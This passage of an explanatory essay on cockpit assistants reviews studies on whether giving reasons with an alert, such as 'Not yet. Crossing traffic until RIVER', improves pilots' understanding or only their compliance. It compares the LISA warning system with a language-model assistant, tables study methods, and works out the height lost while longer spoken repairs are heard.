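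Koo and colleagues did not test what drivers understood, although the paper's subtitle refers to improving "driver understanding". Only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions, differed significantly, so the result needs repeating. The car's message, "Car is braking", was about its own action, while the RIVER assistant's "Not yet" is an instruction to the pilot to change what they are doing, so the two are only loosely similar.

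The timing of a reason may matter as much as its content. Robert, a University of Michigan researcher, told DBusiness that explanations increased people's trust in automated cars only if they came before the car acted. This finding is about trust rather than comprehension, but it is another argument for including the reason in the first message, before a pilot has committed to a plan, for example, "Stay at this level until RIVER, crossing traffic, then descend flight level 240."

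### LISA, an assistant that speaks first

Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025) describes a more recent trial, in simulated cockpits, of LISA (the Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which compares the current flight with patterns from past accidents. When it finds a match, it gives a short warning with a diagnosis and an action, such as "Indicated airspeed unreliable, establish level flight."

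Robertson's team at Dynamic Object Language Labs, the company developing LISA, tested it with 23 pilots, ranging from private pilots to airline captains. Some flew with LISA and the others with an assistant based on a large language model, in two scenarios resembling fatal accidents.

| Scenario | With LISA | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Engine trouble on take-off | 80% recognised it and avoided an accident | None recognised it in time |
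| High-altitude flight near terrain | All finished safely | 64% had a fatal accident |

The results strongly favour LISA but are weak evidence about the value of reasons. LISA spoke up by itself, while the language model mainly conversed with the pilots. The language model also gave wrong advice, which contributed to accidents in at least two cases. In one example, it recommended a flap setting unsuitable for the aircraft. Pilots who followed this advice had understood it correctly. No group flew without an assistant or with a version of LISA that gave only the action, without reasons. Language models have improved since the trial, so that assistant's failure rate doesn't show how often current ones would fail.

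Scientia reports no measure of whether pilots understood LISA's warnings. Some pilots distrusted or ignored them, but without knowing what those pilots thought the warnings meant, nobody can tell whether they disagreed or misunderstood.

### Compliance is not understanding

Much of this evidence is also consistent with the view that reasons merely make people more obedient. A pilot who levels off after hearing "not yet, crossing traffic" may have realised that RIVER is still ahead, or may have obeyed only the "not yet". Pritchett and Hansman similarly point out that when pilots follow an alert's command, an observer can't tell whether they trusted it completely or checked it first and agreed.

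Levelling off is weak evidence that a pilot has understood the restriction, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half of all pilots understand it correctly after a repair. If 95% of them level off, and so do 80% of those who are still wrong about RIVER, then levelling off raises the probability that a pilot has understood only from 50% to 54%. Programming the descent to begin at RIVER is stronger evidence. If 80% of the pilots who understand do this, but only 5% of those who don't, then a pilot who does it has a 94% chance of having understood.

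The studies differ greatly in how closely they looked:

| Study | People | Main outcome | Check on comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sklar and Sarter, vibration | 21 flight instructors | Changes noticed, response time | Pilots identified which of two changes had occurred |
| Dehais and colleagues, fog | 19 pilots | Decision to turn back | Conversation afterwards |
| Dehais and colleagues, robot | 23 robot operators | Decision, gaze, heart rate | Participants said whether they had understood |
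| Saint-Lot and colleagues | 22 controllers | Alerts detected, response time | Interview about the purpose of the flash |
| Pritchett and Hansman | 12 people, no airline crew | Timing of reactions | None |
| Koo and colleagues | 64 students | Driving, attitudes | None |
| LISA | 23 pilots | Accidents avoided | None reported |

Asking people whether they understood is as weak a test here as it was when the painting robot asked, "Did you get that?" The interviews about the flash tested understanding better because controllers had to say what they thought the flash was for.

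Researchers can also infer which information people used. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, reanalysed a collision-detection study with a lens model, a statistical method that relates a person's judgements to the information available. The analysis showed how human judgements resembled the automated ones and how they differed. Counting agreements would not reveal this, because two people may agree with an alert equally often even if the first follows the other aircraft's heading and the second follows its distance.

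A practical test would put pilots in a situation where those who understand the restriction would act differently from those who only obey it. After the repair, a simulated controller could send the aircraft on a new route that no longer passes RIVER. Unlike a pilot who only remembers "not yet", a pilot who knows that the restriction was there because of crossing traffic has a reason to ask whether it still applies.

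Pilots want reasons regardless of how those reasons affect compliance. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot, who wanted to know why a system recommended something, especially when they had expected something else. One said that knowing the reason would let him either accept the advice or tell the system to do it differently. But the four worried more that an assistant would add to their work when a situation became too complex for it.

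### Highlighting RIVER and giving the reason

When the aircraft starts descending early, the assistant can say "not yet" while putting a moving outline around RIVER on the map, with the distance beside it. The spoken message is to stop the descent, and the outline is to correct any false belief about where RIVER is. The assistant can then add the reason, "crossing traffic until RIVER".

The pilot has to find RIVER on the map before getting the reason. A pilot who believes that RIVER is behind the aircraft would take "crossing traffic until RIVER" to mean that the traffic has gone, so the reason alone would confirm the mistake.

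A longer explanation could be clearer, for example: "The controller has kept you at this level until RIVER because another aircraft is crossing your route from the left one thousand feet below you." The table shows the cost if the pilot waits for the end of each version before acting, at 150 words a minute and a descent of 2,000 feet a minute:

| Spoken repair | Words | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
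| "Not yet" | 2 | 0.8 seconds | 27 feet |
| "Not yet. Crossing traffic until RIVER" | 6 | 2.4 seconds | 80 feet |
| The full explanation | 25 | 10 seconds | 333 feet |

The full explanation would use up a third of the thousand feet between the two aircraft. Adding the short reason to "not yet" uses another 53 feet, or none if the pilot stops descending on hearing those two words. There is time for the full explanation before the descent begins.

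Giving a reason also encourages the pilot to check it. A pilot who sees an aircraft pass underneath and decides the danger is over may start down before RIVER anyway, much as crews disregard TCAS when they can see the other aircraft. The words "until RIVER" tie the restriction to the waypoint rather than to whichever aircraft the pilot sees. If the assistant's information is out of date, knowing the reason also lets the pilot say which part, as in "they've turned that traffic away".
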